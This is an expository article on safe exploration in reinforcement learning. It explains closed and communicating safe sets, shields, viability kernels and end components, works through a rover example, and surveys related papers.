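# Estimating a safe set for exploration from confidence intervals, and why it must be closed and communicating

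## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At first the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a simulator, a bad action does little harm because the simulation starts over, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again. Safe exploration is the problem of learning a task without ever doing something disastrous while learning it.

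People often avoid irreversible mistakes by habit. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who lets it barely leave the ground before setting it down again, and who, while still unskilled, keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off. One family of algorithms takes a similar approach. The agent keeps a set of actions, each paired with a place where it has statistical evidence that the action is safe. It takes only the actions in this set, and enlarges the set as it collects data. The set must be closed, so that no action in it can take the agent outside, and communicating, so that the agent can get from any place in the set to any other without leaving it.

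### States, actions and a rover

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees its state s and picks an action a. It receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). A state-action pair (s, a) is a state together with one action available in it. Safety is a property of pairs because the same state can have both a harmless action and a fatal one. The support of a pair is the set of next states with probability above zero.

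A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, from that state on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest value, V*(s).

Consider a rover on another planet, with seven states.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
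| B, base | wait | B | 0 |
| B | east | R | 0 |
| R, ridge | back | B | 0 |
| R | bridge | P | 0 |
| R | shortcut | P with probability 0.9, D with 0.1 | 0 |
| R | down | C | 0 |
| R | climb | L | 0 |
| P, plateau | wait | P | 0 |
| P | return | R | 1 |
| C, crater | wait | C | 0 |
| L, ledge | wait | L | 0 |
| L | leap | R with probability 0.9, D with 0.1 | 0 |
| D, slope | slide | W | 0 |
| W, wreck | any | W | −1 |

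The rover earns a reward only when it returns from the plateau. Its best policy is to cross the bridge and return repeatedly, which earns 1 on every second step. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a value of about 4.74 from the ridge and 4.26 from the base. The support of (R, bridge) is {P}, while the support of (R, shortcut) is {P, D}.

The rover knows the reward column but not the column of next states. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) make the same assumption in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. They justify assuming known rewards by arguing that engineers usually write the reward function themselves.

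### Why the usual guarantees do not help

Most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees rely on optimism. In R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent begins with a model in which every action in every state gives the largest possible reward, and plans as though the model were true. Untried actions therefore look attractive, and the agent tries them. Once it has recorded enough outcomes for a state-action pair, it replaces the optimistic entry with the frequencies it has observed. For seven states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires about 22 billion tries of each pair.

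*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) studies Model-based Interval Estimation (MBIE), which is more selective. The agent keeps confidence intervals, ranges that very probably contain the true values, and plans with the most favourable model inside them. It stops trying a state-action pair as soon as the pair is not worth trying even under that model.

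With either algorithm, the agent learns what a pair does by executing it. If the rover had to take the shortcut only 20 times before it counted the pair as known, its chance of never landing on the slope would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Both algorithms nevertheless have a strong guarantee, called PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes). Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the time steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal from its current state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). They note that the definition does not limit when the bad steps occur or how bad they are.

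Measuring mistakes from the agent's current state is a problem for safety. A wrecked rover receives −1 at every step whatever it does, so with γ = 0.9 its value is −10. The best policy at W is also worth −10, so none of the infinitely many steps after the wreck counts as a mistake.

Strehl and Littman describe a learner whose first action leads to one of two disconnected worlds, one rich and one poor, and note that it would be unfair to penalise the learner for an arbitrary wrong choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that nobody can expect a learner without prior knowledge to guess the one good action at once, and they set their benchmark by the worst starting state. This benchmark compares learners fairly but does not protect the machine. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection with a problem called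 "Heaven or Hell", in which one action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that ends up in Hell still counts as successful on any measure that evaluates it only from its current state onward.

The guarantees are meaningful when mistakes can be undone, either because someone periodically resets the agent or because the environment is ergodic (every state is reachable from every other). But Moldovan and Abbeel observe that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration.

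Roderick and colleagues counted how often agents entered unsafe states in two small simulated worlds, a grid of islands among dangerous cells and a platform game with fatal jumps. MBIE led the agent into an average of 85 unsafe states in the grid and 83 in the game, compared with 5,016 and 542 for R-Max and 915 and 768 for ε-greedy, which mostly takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. Agents confined to an estimated safe set entered none in either world. The unsafe algorithms had the same information about similar pairs as the safe ones, so a difference in information does not explain the gap. MBIE did better than R-Max, but even 83 unsafe states are too many when there is only one machine.

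### Immediate and delayed danger

Even if the rover knows all the rewards, it cannot stay safe just by avoiding actions with negative rewards. This rule deals with immediate danger, where the action itself is the harm. In the rover world, it forbids exactly the actions at W, but the rover has no other actions once it is there.

Delayed danger is the harder case, because an action can look harmless yet make later harm unavoidable. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker, who gets zero reward on losing balance and a negative reward only on falling. Similarly, the rover gets a reward of 0 both for taking the shortcut and for sliding down the slope. But once it is on the slope, it can only slide, and sliding takes it to W.

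Looking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose the rover also refuses any action that can lead to a state where every action has a negative reward. It would then refuse to slide, but it would still allow the shortcut, because the only action on the slope has a reward of 0. Looking one more step ahead would rule out the shortcut here, but not in a world with a longer slope. The check has to trace back from the harm through every step that can lead to it, and consider every possible outcome of each action, including the one-in-ten outcome.

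Driving down into the crater is a mistake that nobody can undo, even though the crater poses no immediate or delayed danger. The rover stays there forever and earns no reward.

If the rover knew the transition function, it could work all this out before moving. Since it does not, the obvious way to learn whether the shortcut can end on the slope is to take the shortcut.

### What the agent must know before its first move

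No algorithm can guarantee safe exploration without prior knowledge of which actions are safe. Suppose an agent is in a state with k actions, one safe and the others fatal, and has no information about which is which. Whatever rule it follows, random or not, it assigns probability 1/k or less to at least one action. If that action is the safe one, the agent survives its first move with probability at most 1/k. Better statistics cannot help, because the agent has no data before its first move. Waiting does not avoid the problem, because it is also an action, and somebody has to know that it is safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), who introduced the SafeMDP algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safety without prior knowledge "an impossible task".

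Designers usually supply two kinds of knowledge. One is an initial safe set, a collection of state-action pairs that the agent may treat as safe from the start. Turchetta and colleagues need this set to contain only a single state with an action that returns to that state, such as (B, wait) for the rover.

Confidence intervals that draw only on data from the same state-action pair are nearly worthless for safe exploration. The rover can wait at the base a million times and learn nothing about driving east. It needs a similarity assumption, which lets data from one place count as evidence about another, with some margin for the difference. In SafeMDP, the assumption is that a measurable safety feature varies smoothly over the terrain, so a reading well above the safety threshold indicates that nearby spots are safe too. Roderick and colleagues use analogies, which match one state-action pair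 with another and bound how far their transition probabilities differ. Their example is Philippe Petit, who would want to practise on a similar wire a few feet off the ground before walking a tightrope between two thousand-foot buildings in 1974. Moldovan and Abbeel also let data about one pair inform another, by allowing uncertainty about different pairs to be correlated, because learning about a pair before visiting it is critical for safety.

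The rover has a practice yard with a harmless copy of every manoeuvre except waiting at the base. The copied shortcut, for instance, also goes wrong one time in ten, but it drops the rover onto level sand. The yard and the track between it and the base lie outside the seven states. The initial safe set includes both of them and (B, wait), and the rover's data come from the yard. The designer has to vouch for how closely the yard resembles the ridge, because practising on a dry copy of the bridge cannot reveal that the real one is icy.

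Other designs give the agent different prior knowledge. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent is given a pessimistic policy and must switch to it before a certain point. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a mentor who shows it what to do on request. The agent still needs some notion of similarity to tell which situations are new enough to ask about. They prove that, even with both, an agent in general either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result only by restricting how complicated the mentor's policy may be.

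*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) identifies a related barrier for an agent with two options. The agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or commit to a baseline policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If every situation is far from all familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to discover where committing would earn a positive reward.

### Two errors of unequal weight

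An agent that judges from samples will misjudge some pairs. If the rover wrongly excludes the bridge from its safe set, it stays at home and forgoes a value of 4.26, but more practice in the yard may correct the error next week. If it wrongly includes the shortcut and uses it regularly, it lands on the slope after an average of ten crossings, and no data can help it after that.

Rewards alone may not prevent a wreck, even if the agent weighs the penalty for one against the gains. Suppose the rover world has no bridge, and the rover shuttles by the shortcut until it wrecks. With γ = 0.9, the gains and the discounted penalty cancel, so the policy is worth 0 from the ridge, the same as sitting at the base. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.94, so an agent that maximises expected discounted reward would choose it and wreck itself with probability 1.

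Turchetta and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, and distinguish this from methods that only reduce risk. Roderick and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent takes no dangerous action at any step of an arbitrarily long run. The allowance δ covers the whole run, which is much stricter than allowing the same risk at each step. A risk of one in a thousand per step adds up to 63% over a thousand steps and approaches certainty as the run continues. For the same reason, the support of a pair matters more for safety than the exact probabilities. If the shortcut failed one time in a thousand instead of one in ten, a rover that kept using it would still end at W.

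The estimate of the safe set therefore has to be cautious. It starts as the initial safe set and adds a pair only when the data and the similarity assumption together rule out every dangerous possibility, so most of its errors are safe pairs left out. An estimate that never grew would be perfectly safe, but the rover would never leave the yard. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that their safety proof would also hold for such a trivial algorithm, and they prove separately that their own estimate adds any pair on its edge once the confidence intervals have narrowed enough to establish the possible routes back from it.

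## Closed sets: every possible next state must also be covered

An agent that takes only approved actions needs an approved action in every state it might reach. Suppose the rover's only approved state-action pairs are (B, wait) and (B, east). Both actions are harmless, but driving east takes the rover to the ridge, where it has no approved action and anything it does next might be unsafe. A set of state-action pairs is closed if every state its actions could lead to also has an action in the set.

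### The definition and what it guarantees

Let Z be a set of state-action pairs, and say that a state is in Z if Z contains at least one pair with that state. Roderick and colleagues call Z closed if, for every pair (s, a) in Z, every next state s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0 is also in Z. A safe set is a closed set in which every pair has R(s, a) ≥ 0.

Adding (R, back) to the rover's list closes it, because driving east leads only to the ridge and driving back leads only to the base. The pair (B, wait) is closed on its own. The single pair at the wreck is also closed, since a wrecked rover stays wrecked, so a safe set needs the condition on rewards to exclude it. Closure depends only on which next states are possible for each pair, not on how likely they are.

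An agent that starts in a closed set Z and picks only actions whose pairs are in Z never leaves Z. The proof is by induction on time. The starting state is in Z by assumption. Suppose the state at step t is in Z. The agent then has at least one permitted action and takes one, so its current pair is in Z. The next state must have had a probability above zero under that pair, so by closure it also has a permitted action. The state at step t + 1 is therefore in Z. If Z is a safe set, every pair the agent uses has a non-negative reward, so it never takes a dangerous action.

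The proof holds however the agent chooses among its permitted actions. The agent can choose at random, pursue reward, explore, or change strategy partway through, so the result is useful for a learner whose policy keeps changing. No weaker property would keep the agent in Z under every such policy. If Z is not closed, it contains some pair (s, a) with a possible next state outside Z, and an agent that takes a in s has a positive probability of leaving Z in one step.

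### Pruning a list until it is closed

The rover knows its rewards, so it could start with every state-action pair whose reward is not negative. That includes 13 of the 14 pairs, all but the one at the wreck. This list is not a safe set, because the danger on the slope is delayed. Suppose for now that the rover also knows all possible next states. It can then repair the list by repeatedly deleting any pair that could lead to a state with no actions left on the list.

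| Round | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (D, slide) | W has no harmless action |
| 2 | (R, shortcut) and (L, leap) | D has no action left |
| 3 | nothing | every possible next state has an action left |

Ten pairs remain, and they form a safe set. The procedure deletes the shortcut in the second round, although the harm lies two steps beyond it. A longer slope would take more rounds, so nobody has to decide in advance how far ahead to look. Every round except the last deletes at least one pair, so in a finite world the procedure always ends.

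The pruning keeps the actions of driving down into the crater and climbing to the ledge, because the rover can wait unharmed in either place. But closure does not stop the rover from getting stuck. It cannot leave the crater, and with the leap removed, it cannot leave the ledge either.

The shortcut has to be deleted even though nine crossings in ten go well. Over 20 crossings, the chance of landing on the slope at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, however harmless the other ten pairs are.

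The surviving list is also the largest safe set in the original list, because the union of closed sets is closed. Any pair in the union belongs to one of the closed sets, so each of its possible next states has an action in that same set, and therefore in the union. The union of all closed subsets of the original list is thus a closed subset that contains all the others.

Pruning finds exactly this subset. At the start, every pair in a closed subset K is on the list. While they all remain there, every possible next state of each pair in K has an action on the list, so the rule deletes none of them. Pruning therefore never deletes a pair from a closed subset, and what remains when it stops is closed.

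The intersection of two closed sets may not be closed. The rover can shuttle between the base and the ridge using (B, east) and (R, back). It can also drive east and then shuttle between the ridge and the plateau, using (B, east), (R, bridge) and (P, return). Both lists are closed, but they share only (B, east), which takes the rover to the ridge and gives it no action to take there. An agent that has established two safe sets separately can therefore merge them without another check, but it must check again if it removes pairs from either one, because the smaller set may not be safe. For this reason the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, which has to leave out every pair it lacks evidence for, finishes with a pruning loop like the one above.

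With infinitely many states, it is less obvious that a largest closed set exists. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) studies random processes without actions, where a set of states is absorbing if the process, once in it, stays there with probability 1. A set may have uncountably many absorbing subsets, and their union may not have a well-defined probability. The paper proves that a largest absorbing subset still exists and that repeated pruning converges to it, though this may take infinitely many rounds.

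When the agent prunes with imperfect knowledge, wrongly deleting a state is harder to repair than wrongly keeping one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to carry out the rounds using recorded driving and robot data. They note that a later round can still remove a state the network wrongly kept, but a wrongly deleted state cannot be restored, and its loss can cause further deletions among the states that lead to it. They therefore protect any state from which a recording shows enough safe steps in a row.

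How much a learned set leaves out can be hard to measure, since the true largest set is usually unknown. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on learned backup policies, reports a comparison for a simple vehicle model at a fixed speed. The learned set covered 98.18% of the grid points in a numerically computed largest set. This is encouraging, but the grid had only two dimensions, and computing the largest set numerically requires much more computation as dimensions are added.

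### Invariant sets, viability and shields

Control theorists usually describe the same idea with states instead of pairs. A controlled invariant set is a set of states, each of which has at least one action that is certain to keep the system in the set. The largest such set within the harmless states is the viability kernel. Wang and Zhang compute it by starting with the set K₀ of all states without a violation and applying

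Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∩ Pre(Kₙ),

where Pre(K) contains the states that have some action leading into K with probability 1. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least n steps. For the rover, K₀ contains every state except the wreck, the first round removes the slope, and then nothing changes. The ridge stays in the kernel because it has other actions besides the shortcut.

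The viability kernel identifies the states the rover can safely be in, but not the actions to avoid there. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) addresses this with the viable set, which contains every state-action pair that leads into the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls the remaining pairs in viable states the critical set. In the rover world, these are the shortcut and the leap, the only fatal mistakes a rover that is still safe can make.

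The same paper describes every state outside the kernel as leading to failure in finite time, which is true only without randomness. When transitions are random, a state outside the kernel is just one from which no policy can avoid failure with certainty. For example, the slope would still be outside the kernel if the rover had an even chance of recovering from each slide.

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, the corresponding device is a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it between a learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. They build it by solving a game in which the environment is an opponent and the agent wins if it never visits an unsafe state. The opponent can pick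 any possible outcome, so unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones, as they do in a closed set. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened.

Shields can also enforce rules that depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds after it is opened. Whether closing the valve is allowed depends on how long it has been open, so the state has to include a timer. With the timer included, the shield again has to keep the system among allowed states.

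The counterpart of the largest safe set is the most permissive shield, which *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines as the shield that allows the most actions in every state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes it as containing every action that any winning strategy would use, and states that the computation needed to build and solve the game is proportional to the number of states. Because that number can be enormous, Alshiekh and colleagues use a simplified model of the environment. The model must allow everything that the real environment can do. If it left out the possibility that the shortcut ends on the slope, the shield would approve the shortcut.

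Recent work on provably safe reinforcement learning uses an equivalent condition. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that from every state in their set of safe states, some sequence of actions keeps every state the system could reach inside that set. The safe actions in a state s are then

{a : every possible next state after (s, a) is a safe state}.

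Every safe state has at least one such action by the assumption, so pairing each safe state with its safe actions gives a closed set. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same test, and verifies an action only if a backup safety controller can handle every possible next state.

Walter and colleagues work with continuous motion, where there are too many possible next states to list, so they enclose those states in a simple geometric shape. A shape that is too large rules out some safe actions but never lets in an unsafe one. A shape that is much too large can also leave a state with no approved action, and then their assumption fails.

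The word "safe" can mislead because some papers define it by the current state alone. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines the safe set as all states that satisfy the constraints now, and the feasible set as the states from which a policy keeps satisfying them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls every state safe unless it is itself a failure, and adds that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. The rover is safe by either definition while it stands on the slope.

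### Is closure too strict?

A closed set must cover every possible next state, even one with a probability of one in a billion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) object to shields this strict. They argue that where chance is involved, one often cannot assume that complete safety is achievable, and a policy that meets the requirement may not exist.

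They are right in some cases. Suppose that each second, whatever the rover does, a meteorite has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrecking it. Every pair then has the wreck among its possible next states, so pruning deletes them all in the first round and the largest safe set is empty. The rover gets no guidance, even though waiting at the base is obviously better than taking the shortcut.

Jansen and colleagues instead use a shield that compares each action's long-run risk with the lowest risk available in the same state, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. If the lowest risk is zero, the shield blocks every action with a risk above zero unless the designer switches it off. In the original rover world, it would forbid the shortcut too. It differs from a closed set only in states where every action carries some risk.

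The usual argument for closure is that a fixed risk per step adds up to near certainty over a long enough run. At one step per second, the meteorite risk comes to about 3% over the first year and 63% over 32 years.

This defence can be made much stronger, because if pruning leaves nothing, no policy has a chance of staying safe forever. Let p be the smallest transition probability above zero, and suppose that pruning deletes every pair within m rounds. If the agent uses a pair that was not dangerous from the start, pruning deleted that pair because one of its possible next states had no actions left. The agent moves to that state with probability at least p, and every pair there was either deleted in an earlier round or dangerous from the start. Repeating this argument shows that the agent takes a dangerous action within m + 1 steps with probability at least pᵐ. The same bound holds for every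 later stretch of m + 1 steps, so the probability of staying safe through k stretches is at most (1 − pᵐ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

Similar results hold for continuous systems. Tkachev and Abate proved one for processes without actions, and the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states one for systems with a controller. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider a system with known dynamics and random disturbances from a known, bounded range. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a non-empty set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Whether such a set exists depends on which disturbances are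 possible, not on their probabilities.

An agent does not have to start in a closed set to have this chance. A rover that takes the shortcut once and then waits on the plateau forever stays safe with probability 0.9. Wu and colleagues use the same two-part structure. They first certify a set that the system never leaves, and then certify a high probability of reaching it safely. So an agent can accept a limited amount of risk and still have a chance of staying safe forever, but only if it eventually settles in a closed set.

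A machine with a limited working life may not need a guarantee of safety over an endless run. Over one day, the meteorite risk is about one in 12,000, and few engineers would cancel a mission because of it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires safety only with high probability and over a finite number of steps, and the argument from endless runs gives no reason to reject this requirement for a mission of known length.

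Designers who require closure have to decide which outcomes count as possible. Most would leave meteorite strikes out of the model, which sets their probability to exactly zero. The noise model can matter just as much. If each movement of a robot includes a normally distributed error, the error has no upper limit, so no bounded region is closed, however small the typical error.

Tkachev and Abate show how sensitive the guarantee is to such choices. They take a process that stays in some region forever with probability 1 and add a tiny chance, at each step, of jumping to a random place, possibly outside the region. Even when this chance is so small that the one-step probabilities barely change, the probability of staying in the region forever drops from 1 to 0. A learning agent therefore has to know which transition probabilities are exactly zero, and a good approximation of them is not enough.

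## Communicating sets: the agent must be able to get back

The ten state-action pairs that remain after pruning form a safe set, but the rover can still get stuck in the crater. In a communicating set, the agent can try any action at any time because it can return to where it was from any state in the set.

### Two definitions that agree

Roderick and colleagues define "communicating" in two ways. Π(Z) is the set of policies that choose only state-action pairs in Z. By their main definition, a closed set Z is communicating if, for every target state s′ in Z, a single policy in Π(Z) reaches s′ with probability 1 from every state in Z. The other definition adapts the textbook notion for a whole MDP and requires much less. For any states s and s′ in Z, some policy in Π(Z) must reach s′ from s with probability above zero, and the policy may depend on both s and s′.

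In a finite set, the weaker definition implies the stronger one. For a fixed target state, let d(s) be the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get there from s with positive probability. The weaker definition makes d(s) finite for every state in Z. A single policy can therefore take, in each state other than the target, an action that may lead one step closer to it. If Z has n states and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, this policy reaches the target within n − 1 steps with probability at least q = pⁿ⁻¹ from any starting state in Z.

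If the agent misses the target, it is still in Z because Z is closed, so it has probability at least q of reaching the target in the next round. The probability of missing k times in a row is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. Roderick and colleagues reach the same result without counting rounds. They let M be the largest probability, over all starting states, of never reaching the target, and show that M ≤ (1 − q)M, which is possible only if M = 0.

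Suppose the way off the plateau were a sandy ramp that the rover gets down on one try in five, sliding back to where it was on the others. The chance of still being on the plateau is about 1.2% after 20 tries and about two in ten billion after 100. The leap from the ledge succeeds nine times in ten, but the rover can't retry after a failure because a failed leap ends on the slope.

The set must also be finite for the argument to hold. Suppose a rover is in an endless corridor where its only action moves it one step outward with probability 2/3 and one step back with probability 1/3. It has some chance of getting from any point to any other, and it never leaves the corridor. But from n steps out, its chance of ever returning to the entrance is 1 in 2ⁿ.

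### Closed or leaky, connected or unconnected

Here, a set is connected if the agent has a positive chance of getting from any of its states to any other using only the set's state-action pairs, and leaky if it is not closed. The rover world has examples of all four combinations of these properties.

| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | (B, east), (R, back), (R, bridge), (P, return): the rover can tour the base, ridge and plateau forever | (B, east), (R, back), (R, down), (C, wait): the rover stays unharmed but cannot leave the crater |
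| Leaky | (R, shortcut), (P, return): the rover shuttles until it lands on the slope | (R, shortcut), (P, wait): the rover may land on the slope, and if it reaches the plateau it stays there |

Only the first set is communicating. The shuttle by the shortcut is the easiest to mistake for a communicating set, because a program that checked only for routes in both directions would accept it.

Two searches of a directed graph can test whether a closed set is communicating. The graph has an edge from s to s′ whenever some state-action pair in the set can lead from s to s′. The first search checks that a chosen state can reach all the others, and the second checks that all the others can reach it. Like the test for closure, this test uses only the support of each pair's transition distribution.

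If two communicating sets share a state, their union is also communicating, because the agent can switch between them at that state. If they share no state, the union is still closed, but its parts may be disconnected. For example, the single pair (C, wait) and the tour of base, ridge and plateau are each communicating, but their union is not. An MDP therefore has a largest safe set but may have several communicating sets that are not contained in any larger communicating set.

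### The same object in formal verification

Researchers in formal verification call a communicating set an end component. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) define it as a non-empty closed set of state-action pairs with a path between every two of its states, which matches the weaker definition above. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) instead requires a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 without leaving the set. Some reinforcement learning researchers call a maximal set of this kind a communicating component.

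An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. As *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, maximal end components are disjoint, so each state lies in one of them or in none. *INTERLEAVE* (2025), which presents a faster algorithm for finding them, adds that every MDP has a unique decomposition of this kind and that computing it takes polynomial time. The rover world has four:

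- the six pairs that wait at or move between the base, the ridge (by the bridge) and the plateau
- waiting in the crater
- waiting on the ledge
- the wreck.

None of them contains the slope or any of the five actions that the rover cannot be sure of undoing: the shortcut, the descent, the climb, the leap and the slide.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an end component as a set of states where the system can remain forever, and states that these components fully capture the long-run behaviour of any decision process. If an agent uses a state-action pair infinitely often, then with probability 1 it also visits every possible next state of that pair infinitely often. The pairs it uses infinitely often therefore form a closed set. The set is also connected, because the agent keeps travelling among them. Every rover therefore spends all but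 a finite number of steps in one of the four components. A safe explorer has to make sure that it is the right one before it knows where the boundaries are.

### Safety as the ability to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety entirely in terms of the agent's ability to return. A crashed helicopter cannot return, and neither can a rover in a steep crater, so a single criterion covers breaking down and getting stuck. They use "ergodic" for environments that most authors would call "communicating". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "ergodic" for the stronger property that the agent returns to a starting state whatever its policy.

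Their agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in. It leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy, and at a random recall time T it has to come back. The recall arrives with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 the agent has about 1,000 steps on average. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π such that

E[ Pr(π reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ,

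where S_T is the state at recall, and the expectation averages over the belief and the outbound journey. Here δ is a safety level, so a higher value is stricter, whereas in a PAC-MDP guarantee δ is the permitted chance of failure.

Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions, each with a counter-example. One is a list of safe state-action pairs. A rover that takes the shortcut once and the bridge after that stays safe with probability 0.9, while a rover that always takes the shortcut is certain to be wrecked eventually. A list can permit or forbid the shortcut, but it cannot limit how often the rover uses it. This is a good objection for an agent that may accept some risk. An agent that may accept none, and that knows which transitions are possible, must never take the shortcut, so a list is enough.

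The agent also needs a plan that will get it back whichever case is true, and knowing that some way back exists does not give it one. Suppose a landslide has cut one of the two tracks down from a peak, and a rover at the top does not know which. If it picks the wrong track, it cannot turn around. A way home exists in either case, but the rover has no plan that works in both.

Planning with average transition probabilities also fails. Suppose a gate on the rover's way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so a rover that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. But the gate's actual state is fixed, so there is a 50% chance that the rover can never get through.

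Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. They turn the list into a world where the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three parallel passages, and a passage is open only if its alternative is true. The agent considers all combinations of truth values equally likely, so it has a chance of getting home exactly when some combination satisfies all the clauses. The problem is hard because one unknown fact can open or close passages in many places, but this kind of correlation also lets an agent learn about a place before going there. Roderick and colleagues avoid the hard problem by accepting only returns that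 are certain, along pairs whose supports the agent has already established, which simple searches can find.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the uncertain returns but replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easy to compute. They plan in the averaged world after all, and charge the agent a penalty for each pair whose transition probabilities it does not know:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′)) ],

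where the sum runs over the next states s′, P is the unknown true probability and p is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero where the agent is sure of the probabilities. They prove that the chance of return calculated this way is never higher than the real one. The computation has two steps. The agent first finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the outbound policy that explores most, subject to the safety level, and both steps are linear programs.

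The penalty makes the method more cautious than necessary. Suppose the rover's only way home is a step that is either always passable, with probability 0.9, or never passable, in which case the rover stays where it is. The penalty is −0.18 per try, so the calculated chance of return is 0.8 instead of 0.9, which doubles the risk of failure from 0.1 to 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same doubling in their grid experiments.

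In these grids, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The agent sees the heights of adjacent squares. An explorer adapted from R-Max soon drops into a pit and stays there, while the safe explorer postpones a descent until it has seen a way back up. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the agent explored.

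The larger experiment simulates a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, with heights from satellite data. The map has 50 × 100 squares, each 20 metres wide. The rover can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it measures nearby heights more accurately than distant ones. Each run lasts 15,000 steps. The entropy in the table measures how uncertain the rover is about the height map, so a larger reduction means it learned more.

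| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The rover without a constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the averaged world, without the penalty, did just as badly. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible, presumably because no unseen slope is certain to be passable when heights are normally distributed.

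These results come from one patch of terrain, and the comparison favours caution because the unconstrained rover failed so early. The theorems bound the risk of a single plan, but the rover makes a new plan after every step, so a safety level of 0.98 does not guarantee a 98% chance of surviving the mission. Roderick and colleagues point out that the method is also limited by its assumption that the agent already has a function for working out transitions from a state's observable features. On Mars this function is the rule about slopes.

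### True and false safe islands

A safe island is a region where the agent can stay unharmed but knows of no safe exit. Roderick and colleagues distinguish true islands, which have no safe exit, from false ones, which have a safe exit that the agent has not yet certified.

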